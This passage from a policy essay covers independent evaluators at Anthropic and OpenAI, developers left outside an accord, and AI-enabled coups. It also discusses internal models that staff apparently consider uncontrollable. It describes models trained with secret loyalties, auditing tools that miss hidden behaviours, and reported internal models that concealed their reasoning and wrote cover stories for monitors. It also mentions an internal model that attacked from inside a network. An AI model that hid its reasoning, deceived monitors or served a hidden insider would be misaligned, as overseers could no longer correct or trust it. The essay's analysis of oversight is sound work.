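| To publish | Its own conclusions; Anthropic can redact non-public information | Their own reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| To object | Can reveal that Anthropic redacted something and whether the findings depended on it | Can use a procedure for settling disputes; Apollo can also explain publicly what limited its work |

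Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, notes that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. OpenAI's terms are narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found them much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and was glad that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but thought the company had retreated from Altman's pledge.

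The right to object is the weakest of the three at both companies. An evaluator can publish a disagreement, but the company still decides whether to train, use or release the model. The company also chooses its evaluators, who may want to be invited back. METR refuses payment, but that removes only one source of pressure. METR also works at both companies and has investigated incidents at both. It may well be the best organisation for the job, but a blind spot in its methods would affect the oversight of two leading developers at once. The earlier arithmetic about reviewers who share blind spots suggests that evaluators add the most when their methods differ.

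### Developers and countries outside these arrangements

None of the companies that publish the best Chinese models, such as Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, has signed the accord, and neither has the French developer Mistral. Microsoft and Amazon haven't signed either, though Microsoft has a separate testing agreement with the Commerce Department. The embedded evaluators work at Anthropic and OpenAI, so they can't observe training as closely at Google, Meta or SpaceX.

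The accord also gives no role to other governments. A regulator in Kenya or Brazil, where millions of people may use these models, gains no right to read or question the auditors' findings. Britain has more influence because its AI Security Institute is good at testing and American companies choose to work with it. One government and a few nonprofits and specialist companies do the overseeing, and they mostly depend on the developers' consent.

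These omissions matter less while the most dangerous models belong to the companies that signed. But OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to have similar abilities soon. The accord's controls would then cover a shrinking share of the systems that can do what Internal Model 1 did.

### Who decides, and who can object

Legitimate oversight requires more than finding faults. If a handful of companies control the most powerful AI, their executives decide how much risk everyone else must accept, including people who never agreed to it and can't vote the executives out. Governments can overrule the companies, as the Commerce Department did in June when its order led Anthropic to shut off two models worldwide. But the customers who lost access, many of them abroad, had no say in that decision either. A fair system would give people affected by a decision a way to learn the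 reasons, challenge them before someone independent, and get a bad decision reversed.

It would also need to address the case in which the overseer is the danger. Most safety measures in this debate are designed for a developer or government that wants to prevent harm but might fail. They offer much less protection against a chief executive or president who wants to use AI to take power.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, examines an extreme form of concentration. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The paper compares the existing competing companies with a single project, perhaps run with the American government, and considers how each would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

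A single project would end the race among Western companies, but it might intensify the race with China, which could see it as a bid for dominance. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, if four American companies and one Chinese company are racing, none knows how capable any team is, μ = 1 and enmity is 0.5, the risk of disaster is 60%. Merging the American companies reduces the risk to zero if enmity stays the same, but only to 50% if the merger raises enmity to 1. These numbers are only illustrative, but Hadshar and Davidson likewise thought that the overall effect on racing was unclear.

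They were also unsure whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer buildings and people to protect and could get more help from intelligence agencies, but it would also be a more valuable target, and rivals might try harder and earlier to steal from it. Protection against foreign spies is also of limited use when an attack comes from inside the company's network, as Internal Model 1's did at OpenAI in the Hugging Face case.

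They tentatively concluded that centralising would probably be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no Western competitor to limit what it could charge or demand, and it would combine the power of a company with that of a government. They thought, though, that the quality of the arrangement mattered more than the number of projects. Events in June support their concern about having only one. When Anthropic's two models went offline, customers could still turn to OpenAI, but a single project would have left them with no Western alternative.

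In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar explained how a small group might use AI to seize a country. People who attempt coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and many others, any of whom might refuse. Advanced AI could do much of this work and remove the protection that their refusal gives. The essay identifies three main dangers:

- *Loyal AI workers.* A leader could replace people who might disobey with AI systems that obey only the leader.
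- *Secret loyalties.* Someone inside a developer could train a model to serve that person while it appears to serve everyone, and the model might then spread through the government and army.
- *Exclusive access.* A few people could have AI for strategy, hacking or weapons design that is far better than anyone else's.

A secretly loyal model complicates the idea of alignment because it does what one insider intends while working against everyone else. Such a model would be hard to detect from outside. The best tool in the *AuditBench* experiment found deliberately hidden behaviours only 58% of the time, even though the behaviours were simple and the model was an older one. Publishing the weights would help examiners a little, but the best evidence would be in the training records, which only the developer and its invited inspectors can see.

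Davidson and colleagues recommended rules against using AI for coups, audits for secret loyalties, and security strong enough to stop a company's own executives from tampering with a model. They also recommended giving several independent institutions access to the strongest models. A legislature or court with access could better resist a president who also had it. None of these measures requires a developer to publish its weights.

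### Models that stay inside the company

The danger of exclusive access became less hypothetical in late November. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than any they had released. More than two dozen sources said many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely, because the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the companies could solve the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models. The companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for their own use.

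The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't easily judge how widespread these views are. But the companies' replies were consistent with much of the account. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said it might slow down or hold back. The public has also seen some of what internal models can do, since one helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis.

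Withholding a model that nobody can control is the cautious choice, and it keeps criminals from using the model. It also creates the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warned about, even if nobody at the company wants power. At most a few thousand employees would then be able to use the strongest AI, and even fewer people would decide what those employees may do with it.

Keeping a model internal can also make its faults harder to find. Users complained publicly about GPT-4o's flattery within days of OpenAI releasing the update, but an internal model has no public users. It may also have weaker safeguards than a released one. OpenAI found that the instructions and controls in its public ChatGPT product could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym tests, but it had not used them in the evaluations that went wrong. Companies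 also use internal models to write code and do AI research, so a misaligned one could affect its monitors or the models that replace it. Mills's sources said the most advanced models sometimes concealed their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

Internal models also weaken NTIA's plan to use the best closed models as a warning of what open ones could soon do. If developers stopped releasing their best models, open models could catch up with the public closed ones within months. Officials without access to the internal models would then get no advance warning from closed models.

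### Accountability without publishing weights

Supporters of concentration have a good reply to much of this. Publishing an uncontrollable model would be an absurd way to hold its developer to account, and inspectors in other industries can read confidential records without making them public, as bank examiners do when they check whether a bank is failing. METR showed that this can work for AI too when it found a discrepancy between Anthropic's public and private reports and published its disagreement with the company.

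But a bank can't choose its examiner, limit what the examiner sees or ignore an order to stop. To give AI evaluators similar independence, a law could require developers to give them access to any model above a certain level of ability, including models the company never plans to sell. An independent body could appoint and pay the evaluators. The evaluators could send redacted evidence to a court or a committee of legislators, who would decide whether the company had good reason to keep it secret. The law could also protect employees who report problems, since Mills relied on insiders to learn about the internal models and future insiders may be less willing to talk.

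A regulator with the power to stop a training run could make mistakes or use that power against a political opponent, so companies would need a right of appeal. Testing institutes from several countries could also share the inspections, which would make it harder for one government to hide a finding. American officials may resist this for the same reason that Anthropic redacted METR's evidence, because it would let foreigners see how the most advanced models work.

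Such a system would be much better than open release at detecting misalignment during training, when a developer can still correct it. It would work less well against a government that had captured the inspectors or was planning to misuse AI. Open models provide some protection against such a government. If they remain only months behind the companies' internal models, a small group can't easily gain an overwhelming advantage, and people outside the government can still build their own defences and investigate attacks, as Hugging Face did. Much of that protection is lost if the gap grows to years.
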